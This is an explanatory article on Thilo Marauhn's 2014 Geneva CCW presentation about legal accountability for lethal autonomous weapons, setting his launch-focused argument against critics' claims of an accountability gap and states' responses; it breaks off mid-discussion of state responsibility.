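# Thilo Marauhn's 2014 presentation on accountability for autonomous weapons

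## What was the 2014 Geneva meeting, and what was Marauhn asked to address?

On 15 May 2014 Thilo Marauhn, professor of international law at the University of Giessen in Germany, spoke about who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm. He was speaking at the first multilateral meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems, held at the United Nations in Geneva from 13 to 16 May. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), his core claim was that responsibility is primarily a matter of command and control, that the decisive moment for establishing it is the launch of the attack, and that the programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would not escape the law. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted a ban on these weapons, so the summary comes from someone on the other side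 of the argument.

A lethal autonomous weapons system, or autonomous weapon, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone is not one if its operator picks each target. States had not agreed on a definition in 2014, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2014) noted in a report it issued days before the Geneva meeting. Most of the delegations in Geneva thought it was too early to attempt one. Most also took the term to mean weapons that nobody had yet developed, so the argument about responsibility concerned hypothetical cases.

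### The treaty and the mandate

States held the meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the convention aims to prohibit or restrict weapons that may cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. States adopted it in 1980 and it entered into force on 2 December 1983, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). Its specific rules are in separate protocols, each on one type of weapon. The UN's 2014 edition contains protocols on non-detectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The 1995 laser protocol mattered most to the campaigners because states had used it to ban a weapon pre-emptively, and speakers in Geneva referred to it many times.

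On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the UN Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded, and several, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted to take up the subject under the CCW. The treaty's parties agreed to do so at their annual meeting on 15 November 2013, less than six months after Heyns presented his report.

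The states agreed only that the chair would convene four days of informal talks "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area and then report to the next annual meeting "under his own responsibility".

That mandate did not allow participants to adopt a rule, or even a common position. The next step was up to the Meeting of High Contracting Parties, the yearly meeting of the treaty's member states. That body works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The May talks produced a report in the name of their chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel. Delegates saw a draft on the last afternoon and accepted it with minimal edits. Wareham explains that they did not debate it in the usual CCW way because it was the chair's own document and not something the attending states endorsed.

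Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* reports that the annual meeting in November 2014 considered whether to extend the mandate for the talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, each of which produced a report for a meeting of the states parties. A formal Group of Governmental Experts, the format campaigners had wanted from the start, then took over.

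The chair had invited outside experts to "kick off" each session, and delegations then commented and asked questions. A presentation like Marauhn's could therefore influence how diplomats thought about a problem, but it had no legal force and did not commit Germany or any other state.

### Marauhn's place on the agenda

The talks opened at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 13 May in Room XIX of the Palais des Nations, with remarks by Michael Møller, acting head of the UN's Geneva office (Møller 2014, in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*). Representatives of 86 governments attended, along with UN agencies, the ICRC and registered non-governmental organisations. After a general debate, the sessions covered technology, ethics, law and military operations.

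The meeting covered law in two sessions, and the division between them affects how one should read Marauhn's talk. The agenda, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2014), scheduled international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, for Wednesday afternoon. In that session, the experts discussed whether an autonomous weapon could comply with that law. They asked, for instance, whether it could tell civilians from combatants, or whether its use could respect the rule against civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Thursday morning covered "other areas of international law", for which the organisers set three topics and assigned one speaker to each.

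Marauhn spoke first, under the title "Responsibility and accountability". The question on the agenda was what impact autonomous weapons could have "on responsibility and accountability for violations of international law". Heyns, of the University of Pretoria, followed on human rights law. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy then spoke on the law governing when a state may resort to force, as opposed to how it must fight. Sierra Leone's ambassador, Yvette Stevens, chaired the panel, which began late in the morning because comments on the previous day's legal presentations had continued into that day.

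Marauhn's task was to address who can be held to account when an attack with an autonomous weapon has broken the law. Three other experts had addressed the day before whether such weapons could obey the law of war. One can be pessimistic about compliance and still think it is clear who would be accountable, or the reverse. The agenda paired "responsibility" with "accountability" without defining either, so Marauhn had to decide how much of the law to cover.

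Marauhn had worked on drones before he took on the task. He holds the Chair for Public Law and International Law at Justus Liebig University Giessen, according to the university's profile page *Prof. Dr. Thilo Marauhn*. From May 2010 to June 2012, his chair ran a research project whose German title translates roughly as "Containing unmanned armed systems through international law". The German Foundation for Peace Research (Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung) funded the project, and Marauhn drew on the findings for an article in the foundation's 2013 volume on unmanned armed systems, *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme*.

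That article is mainly about aircraft that people fly by remote control. Marauhn classed armed drones, like fighter planes, as carriers of weapons rather than weapons themselves. He accepted that this might change if unmanned aircraft could one day decide autonomously to attack, but said that would need a separate examination. He also insisted on a qualitative difference between partly automated aircraft and fully automated processes, and wanted lawyers to assess the systems in service before turning to future ones. He was invited to Geneva to address a question about such future systems.

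### Three forms of responsibility

International law attaches consequences to an unlawful attack in several ways. Three of them recur throughout the debate, and people who use the word "accountability" often switch between them.

State responsibility is a state's liability under international law for breaches attributable to it, and it includes a duty to make reparation. If an artillery crew shells a village market without first making the checks that international humanitarian law requires, the breach is attributable to the state because the crew belongs to its armed forces. The state owes reparation even if nobody in the crew goes to prison.

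Individual criminal responsibility means that a person can be punished for a crime, such as a war crime. It normally requires a guilty state of mind. A guard who deliberately shoots a prisoner of war commits a war crime. If the guard's rifle goes off during cleaning and kills the prisoner, it is not murder, because the guard did not mean to kill anyone.

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about. For example, a court can convict a captain who learns that soldiers in the company are beating detainees and does nothing, even if the captain never took part in the beatings or ordered them. Ordering the beatings would be a separate basis for liability.

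The phrase "command and control" in Marauhn's core claim means something different. It is a military term for the arrangements through which commanders direct their forces: who may give which orders, who supervises, and who can call off an attack. An argument that responsibility is a matter of command and control can therefore cover a commander's own orders and decisions as well as the failure to restrain subordinates.

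### The alleged accountability gap

By May 2014, many people believed that autonomous weapons would fall outside all the law on individual guilt. This alleged problem is called the accountability gap, in which an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can be held legally responsible for it.

The best-known early version is "Killer Robots", a 2007 article by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. He started from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, because we owe at least that much to the people we kill. He then considered who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrongly, and a machine that learns and chooses for itself will do things they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer accepts a risk by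 sending the machine out, but the more it selects its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for a particular choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since none of the three could properly be held responsible.

He was writing about highly autonomous machines, and accepted that an officer who uses simpler "smart" weapons remains responsible. In his account, the responsibility gap appears only above a certain level of autonomy, and he did not claim to know exactly what that level is.

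Human Rights Watch brought the argument into law and policy in November 2012, when it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Wareham calls it the first in-depth report on the subject by a non-profit organisation. *Losing Humanity* considers whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot could be held responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory. It also explains more concretely than Sparrow why this matters, arguing that the prospect of punishment deters unlawful killing and that victims have an interest in seeing someone answer for what happened to them. Human Rights Watch asked for a pre-emptive ban on several grounds, including the accountability problem and doubts that the weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants.

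Heyns's 2013 report to the Human Rights Council was more guarded. He wrote of a "potential" gap, which might arise because so many people are involved in building an autonomous weapon and deciding to deploy it. On command responsibility, he questioned whether commanders would understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal liability for what the weapon did. He also mentioned a possible remedy, assigning responsibility in advance as a condition of using the weapon. He asked states for a moratorium. After the report, according to the Arms Control Association, civil society groups pressed the CCW's members to hold the Geneva talks. In March 2014 the ICRC held its own expert meeting, and the published papers include one by Heyns on accountability and responsibility. Twenty-one states sent representatives, so some governments had encountered the problem before Marauhn spoke.

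Human Rights Watch and Heyns both drew on Sparrow, so these three texts are not independent sources. None of the three had an actual case to examine. They offer an argument, and it is best to consider it in its strongest form.

Suppose an army acquires an autonomous weapon that has passed every test and legal review. A commander sends it on a lawful mission, and in circumstances nobody foresaw, it attacks a group of civilians. A soldier who knowingly chose that target would be a war criminal. But the programmer finished work years ago and never intended such an attack, and the commander neither ordered it nor had any reason to expect it. A prosecutor can't rely on command responsibility either, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. The state may still owe compensation, but no human being is answerable for the deaths.

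Accidents with ordinary weapons can end the same way. Those who argue that there is an accountability gap think this case is worse because it can happen without misconduct by anyone, and because it should become more common as designers leave more of the targeting to software. At the third informal meeting, Geiss (2016) explained in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the usual models of accountability depend on some control or foreseeability, and that higher autonomy means less of both.

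Marauhn told the delegates to start the search for a responsible person with whoever launched the attack. That starting point follows if one describes the weapon's selection of a target as carrying out a decision the commander had already made. If one describes it instead as a new decision, made between the commander's order and the deaths, the commander seems to have had no part in it.

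## What did Marauhn argue?

The best evidence for what Marauhn said in Geneva comes from two critics of autonomous weapons rather than from a text of his talk. Wareham summarised the talk in three sentences in a report for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published four months after the meeting. She worked from notes she took with colleagues from Human Rights Watch, Harvard Law School and the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. David Akerson replied to Marauhn in the same session on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which had co-founded the campaign. His reply appears in ICRAC's *Second statement on legal issues to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting* (2014).

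Other records of the day add little. Reaching Critical Will's online archive, *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, lists the expert talks from the first legal session but none from the second, in which Marauhn spoke. The editorial in the group's newsletter the next morning does not mention him. Acheson (2014), in *Meaningful deliberation*, credits an argument very similar to Marauhn's to the US delegation and to Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School, who had spoken on the Wednesday. According to Acheson, they argued that humans stay involved because commanders judge the operational context and decide to deploy the weapon.

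We can be most confident that Marauhn focused on the launch, because Wareham and Akerson both report it. Akerson also gave his version in front of the panel, where Marauhn could have objected to a bad paraphrase. Wareham is the only source for everything else. She had no obvious reason to invent it, but her three-sentence summary must leave out most of the talk, probably including some of Marauhn's qualifications.

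### Command and control

According to Wareham, Marauhn described responsibility as primarily an issue of command and control and "not a technical one". Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to hunt tanks along a country road, and it destroys a line of tractors. On Marauhn's approach, a lawyer would start by asking who ordered the mission, who chose that road, who was supervising and who could have called off the attack. Investigators can identify those people even if engineers never explain why the software mistook the tractors for tanks.

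Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel who spoke that afternoon, expected armed forces to organise control of autonomous weapons this way. According to Wareham, he thought it would most likely be part of the normal chain of command and lie with the military commander in charge.

The argument assumes that the commander understands the weapon. An officer who doesn't know how it behaves near farm traffic commands it only in name. Someone must therefore have tested the weapon and told the officer what it will probably do in particular surroundings, which is technical work. Wareham's phrase "not a technical one" is more plausibly a claim about where to look for the responsible person than a claim that engineering facts don't matter, though the wording allows either reading.

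She also doesn't record how much control Marauhn thought was enough. A commander may be unable to call off an attack once the weapon flies out of radio contact. One could say that the commander has then lost control, or that the commander exercised it beforehand by choosing the weapon, the area and the length of the mission. Marauhn's emphasis on the launch fits the second view much better.

### "The launching of the attack"

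Wareham puts "the launching of the attack" in quotation marks, so the phrase is probably Marauhn's own. Akerson paraphrased it as "the release of a weapon". With an ordinary bomb these are the same moment, but with an autonomous weapon they can be hours apart. In the tractor case, the commander might release the weapon at six in the morning and the weapon might not open fire until eight. If the attack begins only at eight, no human is acting at that moment, and Marauhn would have conceded the critics' point. His argument works only if the launch is at six, which is how Akerson understood it.

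Marauhn's argument is about the decision made at six o'clock, when a person chose to use this weapon on this road, against this type of target, at an hour when farmers might be out. People who say that the machine decides are thinking of eight o'clock, when the weapon picks out the tractors without anyone approving that choice. The US delegation had given a reason to focus on the person's decision on the first day of the meeting. According to Wareham, it held that weapons do not make decisions, because people set the criteria and the machine only matches what it detects against them. If that is right, the attack on the tractors is a failure in carrying out the commander's decision, much like a shell that lands in the wrong field.

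This gives investigators a human decision to examine, though it does not make the commander guilty. They can ask the same questions they would ask an artillery officer, such as whether the commander knew that farmers used the road in the morning, whether trials had shown that the weapon confused tractors with tanks, and whether a shorter mission would have been enough.

Fixing responsibility at the launch could also limit what counts against the commander. Wareham's phrase, the "decisive point in time for establishing responsibility", might mean that someone must answer for the launch itself. It might also mean that a court should judge people only by what they knew at the launch, which would protect commanders from hindsight. Marauhn may have intended both, and neither Wareham nor Akerson gives enough detail to tell.

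The commander would probably not have to foresee the particular victims. An officer who shells a town at night doesn't know who will die, but can foresee that civilians will. In the same way, a commander who knows that a weapon often misidentifies farm vehicles can foresee mistaken strikes on a farm road without predicting which vehicle it will hit. The launch argument is strongest in cases like this.

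It is much weaker if the weapon does something of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Akerson accepted that someone could be accountable for releasing the weapon, but he did not think the release was the last decision in the process.

The accounts also leave open how long after a launch an attack can still be attributed to the decision to launch. This seems reasonable after two hours, but less so if the weapon has been patrolling for three months. A commander might also learn after the launch that refugees are on the road, and do nothing even though the weapon could still be recalled. Taken literally, a rule that only the launch counts would ignore this failure. An inquiry into command and control would cover it, and Marauhn did say that the issue was "primarily" one of command and control. The most charitable reading is that he saw the launch as the main decision but not the only one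 that could matter.

### Programmers, commanders and civilian supervisors

Wareham ends her account of the talk by reporting that the programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would not escape international humanitarian law or criminal law. She doesn't explain "civilian supervisor", but Marauhn presumably meant someone like a defence official or contractor who oversees an operation without holding military rank. Including civilian supervisors makes sense if responsibility follows actual control, since an army could otherwise avoid liability by putting a civilian in charge.

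Marauhn's list, as Wareham gives it, leaves out the manufacturer and the robot, which are both on the list in *Losing Humanity*. Leaving out the robot follows naturally from his view that the issue is one of command and control. He may have left out the manufacturer because he was focusing on criminal law, and injured people would more often sue a manufacturer for damages. Neither account mentions him discussing such lawsuits. Human Rights Watch (2014) argued in its own statement that day that they would probably fail too, partly because US law generally gives defence contractors immunity.

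The argument is harder to apply to programmers, who may finish their work years before the launch and usually have no say in where or when a commander uses the weapon. If the launch is decisive, the argument needs a further rule to connect the programmer to it. The case is easy when someone secretly writes code to make the weapon attack ambulances, because that person foresaw the crime and contributed to it. An honest mistake is very different, and Wareham does not report how Marauhn would have treated a programmer who made one.

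Wareham's sentence fits two meanings of "would not escape". Marauhn may have meant only that these people remain subject to the law, so that a prosecutor could charge them if they had the required knowledge and intent. Hardly anyone in the debate would deny this, and it is compatible with an accountability gap, since a person can be subject to the law and still be innocent. He may instead have meant that whenever an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm, at least one of these people will be criminally liable. That would close the gap, but he would need to explain who is liable when everyone acted carefully and the weapon still killed civilians. The first, weaker claim is safer to attribute to him.

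Even less is on record about the other forms of responsibility. Wareham writes that Marauhn "focused on state responsibility and individual criminal accountability", then moves directly to command and control. She reports nothing about when an attack would be attributable to a state or what the state would owe the victims. Neither she nor Akerson attributes to him any statement on command responsibility. Wareham records that the Australian delegation asked about it, using the example of an existing guided weapon that unexpectedly misses its target, but she records no answer. Human Rights Watch argued that the doctrine would fail where a commander could not foresee the violation and had no way to punish the robot afterwards. Marauhn may have thought he could do without command responsibility, because someone who launches an unlawful attack is liable for their own act, but nothing in the two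 accounts confirms that he made this point.

### From the launch to "meaningful human control"

Nine months after the Geneva meeting, Marauhn spoke at a conference called "Dehumanization of Warfare" at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). His subject was meaningful human control, the proposed standard that people must keep a real, informed say over attacks. Wareham calls it the main point of common ground among states in Geneva, though India and the United States seemed hesitant. Its meaning was disputed then and still is. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who spoke in Geneva on ethics, wanted such control over each use of violent force. By that standard, a careful decision to launch at six o'clock would not be enough if nobody controlled the strike at eight. Anyone who thinks the launch is decisive therefore has a reason to be wary of the phrase.

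The conference report by Singer and Neugebauer (2015), *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung*, summarises each panel without naming the speakers. One passage in the summary of the final panel rejects meaningful human control as a standard for debates about international humanitarian law. According to this passage, the existing law already has sufficient rules, including for situations in which events are separated in time and place. This is probably Marauhn's contribution, because his later chapter is on the same concept and has a section on time and place.

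Another passage from that panel is even closer to the Geneva argument. The speaker argued that handing the decision over to the system creates a link to a human being that lasts through everything that follows. The speaker saw the requirement of intent as a serious obstacle, especially in borderline cases where someone foresees possible harm and goes ahead anyway. The speaker may not have been Marauhn, because the panel also covered international criminal law separately, and the passage may come from whoever spoke on that topic. The opening panel had reached a related conclusion, that autonomy does not change the rules on responsibility, especially not when someone deliberately gives up control by using a weapon that learns. The basic idea evidently had support among the conference's participants.

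Marauhn's chapter "Meaningful Human Control – and the Politics of International Law" appeared in *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018), edited by Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, Robert Frau and Tassilo Singer. A catalogue entry, Marauhn (2019), *The Notion of Meaningful Human Control*, lists the same twelve pages under a more neutral title that refers to the law of armed conflict instead of politics. The published title and the chapter's structure both emphasize politics, and the longest section, at about four pages, is "The Politics of Terminology". That heading suggests that Marauhn treated the phrase "meaningful human control" partly as a negotiating move. That would fairly describe its use in Geneva, where delegations could endorse "meaningful" control without agreeing on what it ruled out. Waxman had warned there that the concept could call many existing weapons into doubt.

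The next section, "Time and Place as Challenges of Targeting", addresses the difficulty in the tractor case. A commander's information about a road at six may be wrong by eight, and the weapon may have travelled a long way by then. If the launch is the decisive moment, the commander's judgement has to remain good until the weapon fires. The passage from the conference suggests that Marauhn thought the existing rules could deal with such delays and distances, and that no new standard was needed.

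Marauhn then turns to "Cognition (Predictability) and Volition (Intent) as Elements of Human Control". Criminal lawyers commonly divide intent into what a person knew and what a person wanted. The heading applies this division to control over a weapon, which defines control in terms that courts already know how to examine. Commanders can know what the weapon will do only if it is predictable enough, and the result is fully attributable to them only if they wanted or at least accepted it.

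The chapter then discusses whether machines can make "value-based and discretionary" decisions, such as weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage. It ends with a short section on meeting the challenges of autonomous weapons through "contextual application of the law", which again points to applying existing rules to the circumstances of each use.

This looks like a refinement of the 2014 position. Marauhn still seems to have relied on existing law and on human decisions made before the weapon fires, but he now explicitly includes predictability and intent, which are not explicit in Wareham's summary. He may well have mentioned both in Geneva too, since a three-sentence summary could have left them out. But if predictability is an element of control, a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can predict lacks part of that control from the start, even though the commander made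 the decision to launch.

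## How did others at the meeting respond?

David Akerson is the only participant recorded as answering Marauhn by name. Others discussed accountability in the same session and at other times that week, and some of their remarks support or weaken his argument. But several of them spoke before Marauhn, and the rest are not recorded as replying to him.

### Akerson's reply

Akerson commented on all three speakers on the Thursday panel, so only part of his short statement concerned Marauhn. In the text that ICRAC (2014) published, he agreed that lawyers could establish accountability at the moment of release. But he argued that this settles less than it seems to when the weapon is autonomous, because the commander delegates authority to the machine, which makes a further decision after the last human one. Wareham writes that Akerson "rebutted" the focus on the release of the weapon, which overstates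 the disagreement.

Marauhn has a fairly good answer to the point about delegation. Commanders delegate all the time, and an officer who leaves the choice of targets to a lieutenant can still be answerable for giving the lieutenant that task. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, like the US delegation, denied that a machine decides anything, and told delegates on Tuesday not to "anthropomorphize machines". But delegating to a machine is different, because a court can't try software as it could try a lieutenant who orders fire on a line of tractors. A prosecutor then has one fewer person to examine, so accountability depends more on the decision to launch.

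Akerson expected someone to object that the machine is only following a program that people wrote. He replied that the program is part of the system, so a system running its own program is under its own control. His argument seems to apply equally to a homing missile, whose guidance software is also part of the missile, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the pilot who fires it less responsible. If autonomous weapons are different, the reason must be something other than the program being part of the weapon.

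Unpredictability is a better candidate. Akerson argued that these systems are so complex that people cannot, in practice, anticipate the conditions a system will meet or predict how it will behave. He said this would be true even if the system worked as programmed. In the tractor case, investigators might find that nothing was defective and that the software had followed its code on a road unlike any in its trials.

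Marauhn can partly answer this, since a court can judge a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon to a farm road. Commanders can also limit what the weapon will encounter. Israel suggested this on Thursday before Marauhn spoke, proposing that a system be restricted to a specific territory, set of targets or task, and programmed to wait for human input when the situation is unclear. On Wednesday, the United States had described a similar requirement that systems be able to self-destruct or hold fire in unexpected conditions.

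These precautions help only if the software detects that something is unusual. If it classifies a tractor as a tank with high confidence, nothing triggers a pause. A commander may also have good grounds to trust a weapon that then does something new, and the launch argument is weakest in that case.

Akerson also doubted that only human beings would program these weapons, since engineers were increasingly automating the writing of code. Automated coding was partly a forecast in 2014 and is now ordinary practice. Akerson's objection does little to weaken Marauhn's argument about commanders, who choose to launch the weapon regardless of who or what wrote its code. It is a bigger problem for his claim that the programmer would not escape the law, because if no person wrote the faulty part, a prosecutor would have to look for whoever tested or approved the software.

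Akerson ended by asking whether this implies a "progressive release of control and responsibility from humans to machines". Wareham records no answer. Marauhn could have replied that people do not lose responsibility just by giving up control. A driver who lets go of the steering wheel has less control of the car but is no less to blame if it crashes. A commander who gave up control would lose responsibility too only if he or she had done nothing wrong in giving it up, and Akerson does not explain in the statement when that would be the case.

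### The unexpected unlawful act

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch tried to describe such a case. She spoke in the same session as Akerson and did not mention Marauhn. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*, she accepted that a person who intentionally makes or uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime could presumably be held criminally responsible. She thought a scenario in which the robot "unexpectedly committed an unlawful act" was both more likely and more troublesome.

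Docherty said that in this scenario there would be no human to hold directly responsible for the decision to attack. Marauhn would have disputed this, because he thought the decision to attack is made at launch, when a human is involved. Docherty did not argue for her claim before turning to indirect forms of liability.

Her case against command responsibility rested largely on the commander's inability to foresee the violation. But by her own definition, the doctrine also covers commanders who should have known, such as one who didn't expect an attack because they never read the trial results. Her argument therefore applies only to attacks that a careful commander could not have foreseen. The share of unexpected attacks that fit this description depends on how predictable the weapons turn out to be.

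Heather Roff, another ICRAC speaker, had raised a more basic difficulty with command responsibility that morning. Her statement, reproduced in Sauer (2014), *ICRAC statement on legal issues to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, responded to Wednesday's legal panel and to French questions about the doctrine. She pointed out that command responsibility requires effective control over a subordinate, measured by the ability to prevent or punish crimes, and does not connect a commander to a weapon. Her objection does not affect an argument based on the commander's own decision to launch.

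Roff also argued that effective control is impossible because autonomous systems behave probabilistically and are therefore unpredictable. But probabilistic behavior is not necessarily unpredictable. Artillery shells also scatter probabilistically, and gunners know the pattern well enough to aim a safe distance from a village. Her point about systems that learn is more serious, because a system that changes after testing may not behave as it did then.

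Docherty considered civil suits against programmers and manufacturers. Besides the immunity that US law generally gives defence contractors, she mentioned the practical obstacle that victims usually have to bring such suits themselves, and many people in a war zone lack the money and access to do so. She did not discuss whether a grossly careless programmer could face criminal charges, so her case against programmer liability is incomplete. As far as the record shows, Marauhn's case is also incomplete.

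She concluded that autonomous weapons would create a "potentially insurmountable accountability gap". She repeated the concerns about deterrence and victims from *Losing Humanity* and added that the gap would infringe the right to a remedy under human rights law. These are reasons to care about the gap if it exists. If every prosecution would end in acquittal, a victim's family would take little comfort from the fact that everyone involved remains subject to the law.

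### What governments said

Eight states spoke in the discussion after Marauhn's panel, and three of them commented on who would be accountable, according to Wareham's summaries. Brazil said that it would be difficult to ensure criminal accountability or personal responsibility, and asked whether the weapons represented a "paradigm shift". Wareham records no reasons for Brazil's doubt, so her summary shows little more than that a government was worried.

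Australia asked a more pointed question, about a guided weapon that misses its target. If lawyers accept that nobody can be convicted for such a miss, one could ask why an autonomous weapon needs different treatment. A critic would answer that the person firing the missile had at least chosen a lawful target, whereas an autonomous weapon may hit the target it selected and still kill the wrong people. Whether that difference matters is an important part of the dispute between Marauhn and Akerson.

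The United States said that it seemed a human must decide how to program an autonomous weapon, and that it could foresee someone using one in a way that constituted a criminal attack. Both remarks fit Marauhn's view, though the second describes deliberate misuse, for which Docherty saw no difficulty in holding someone responsible. The US delegation had come closer to his position in Wednesday's session on ethics, when it said that humans remain responsible for deciding when and where to deploy these weapons, and for doing so legally.

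Other governments had raised accountability on Tuesday, two days before Marauhn's talk. Norway worried that the limited human role "could end with no one being responsible". Pakistan and the Holy See spoke of an "accountability vacuum", and Ecuador asked who would be responsible for war crimes. Brazil's comment suggests that Marauhn did not persuade every delegation.

Sweden took a different position in Wednesday's legal session. Boulanin and Grip report in *Humanitarian arms control* that Sweden considered it beyond dispute that states are ultimately responsible for the weapons they use in war. In Sweden's view, this holds even if the decision to use force is spread among the machine, the programmer, the operator and the military command. This position avoids most of the difficulties about foresight and intent because it does not require finding a guilty individual, but it does not address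 Docherty's concern about punishment.

Boulanin and Grip say that for Germany, unlike Sweden, the question of who or what is accountable "remained a contentious issue". The candidates they list are the machine, the programmer, the producer, the commander who ordered the mission, the operator in charge of oversight, and the state. But they cite Marauhn's own paper for the session as the source for the German view. He attended as an invited expert, so this is better read as his description of the debate than as German policy. Their list also suggests that he considered more candidates than the three in Wareham's summary, including the producer and the machine. He may well have set out the disagreement before giving his own answer, but Boulanin and Grip do not report that answer.

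### Marauhn among the experts

Marauhn broadly agreed with the three lawyers who had spoken on Wednesday that existing law was adequate. According to Wareham, Nils Melzer called the law "adequate" to regulate the use of autonomous weapons and observed that any weapon can be used unlawfully. Waxman said that the same rules apply to autonomous weapons as to other weapons, and he challenged the idea that complying with those rules inherently requires human judgment. Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva was a little more cautious and thought that lawyers would have to interpret existing law to fit the particular features of these weapons.

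Roff saw a tension between this optimism and accountability. She argued that if an autonomous weapon meets the law's standard of reasonable judgment, any killing it carries out is either reasonable or an accident, and nobody is criminally liable in either case. Nobody is criminally liable when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake either, so this is not a decisive objection. But it means the Wednesday panel's confidence about compliance did not help answer Marauhn's question, and may have made it harder.

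The experts disagreed more about predictability than about whether the law was adequate. Sassòli called predictability imperative but added that every weapon can malfunction. France rightly asked him what "predictable" meant and how predictable an autonomous weapon would be, but Wareham gives no answer. Acheson (2014), in *Law and morality*, argued that predictability falls as autonomy rises, which would make it hard to review the most autonomous systems for legality before an army uses them. If that is right, commanders would also have little reliable information when deciding whether to launch them.

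Christof Heyns, who spoke directly after Marauhn, stressed the "great degree of unpredictability" of truly autonomous weapons and regarded meaningful human control as a useful starting concept. In an e-mail the following week, which the Arms Control Association quoted, he reported a lot of interest at the meeting in ensuring such control "over each attack". Unlike Marauhn and the Wednesday panel, he thought that new legal concepts would be necessary.

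How far the two men disagree depends partly on what counts as an attack. If a commander sends a weapon out for two hours and it fires on three groups of vehicles, that could be one attack or three. A careful launch might satisfy Heyns's standard if it is one attack, but if it is three, the commander would need some control over each strike, and a decision made at the start would probably not be enough.

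Of the military speakers, Colonel Richter came closest to Marauhn, expecting control to lie with the commander in the normal chain of command. But he was predicting how armed forces would organise themselves, not how well commanders would understand the weapons. Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy, speaking in the same afternoon session, warned that human control would degrade over the long term. Both could be right, since the chain of command could stay the same while the commander had less and less influence over what the weapons did.

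### What entered the record

On Friday morning Ambassador Stevens gave an oral summary of the session in which Marauhn had spoken. According to Wareham, she said the debate had raised the need for "remedies for the accountability gap". That wording implies that the gap exists, which Marauhn denied, at least on the stronger reading of his argument. Her summary covered issues that people had raised, and the states had not agreed to it.

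Most governments were by then focused on other issues. Just Security's *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons*, which draws on delegations' spoken statements, identifies four from the week: the topic's place on the international agenda, the need for ethical and political discussion, meaningful human control, and legal reviews of new weapons. Accountability is not among them, but it was present indirectly in the argument about human control. In *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, Acheson reports the United States' objection that the phrase "meaningful human control" does not capture the full range of human activity in developing, acquiring, deploying and using these weapons. This objection fits Marauhn's focus on decisions made before a strike.

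In his report, the chair, Ambassador Simon-Michel, was more cautious than Stevens. He wrote that a number of delegates had questioned whether autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, and had asked whether anyone could establish responsibility for violations of international law. In the section on ethics, he also noted an argument much like Marauhn's, that the commander or operator would decide to use force. He did not choose between these views. The doubts he recorded concerned states as well as individuals. Some delegates had therefore gone further than Docherty, whose statement dealt only with people and companies, and had questioned what Sweden thought was beyond dispute.

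## Does the decision to launch settle who is responsible?

The decision to launch an autonomous weapon settles much of the question of whether a state is responsible. It settles much less about the criminal responsibility of the commander who made it, because a court also has to establish what the commander knew and intended.

A commander releases a weapon for six hours over an area that, according to careful reconnaissance, holds only military vehicles. In the fourth hour a bus drives in, and the weapon destroys it and kills the passengers. Consider three versions:

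- In trials, the weapon mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. The commander knew this.
- In trials, it mistook one civilian vehicle in 10. The commander knew this too.
- A programmer secretly put civilian vehicles on the weapon's list of targets. Nobody else knew.

### State responsibility

State responsibility requires both attribution and a breach, and attribution is simple here. Geiss argued in 2016 that when a member of a state's armed forces decides to deploy an autonomous weapon, everything the weapon does is attributable to that state. This argument covers all three versions of the bus case and is the best legal support for treating the launch as decisive, although Geiss does not mention Marauhn.

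It is harder to say whether the strike breached an obligation. The general law of state responsibility does not require fault, but the particular rule at issue may. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in their SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe an unresolved dispute about the rule against making civilians the object of attack. Some lawyers think the rule covers only deliberate attacks, in which case an honest mistake about a bus does not breach it. A reckless attack could still violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and attackers must also take all feasible steps to check that their targets are military. Carrie McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, sees no special difficulty with state responsibility, because it does not depend on proof of intent. That seems to overlook a difficulty if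 some of the underlying rules themselves require fault.

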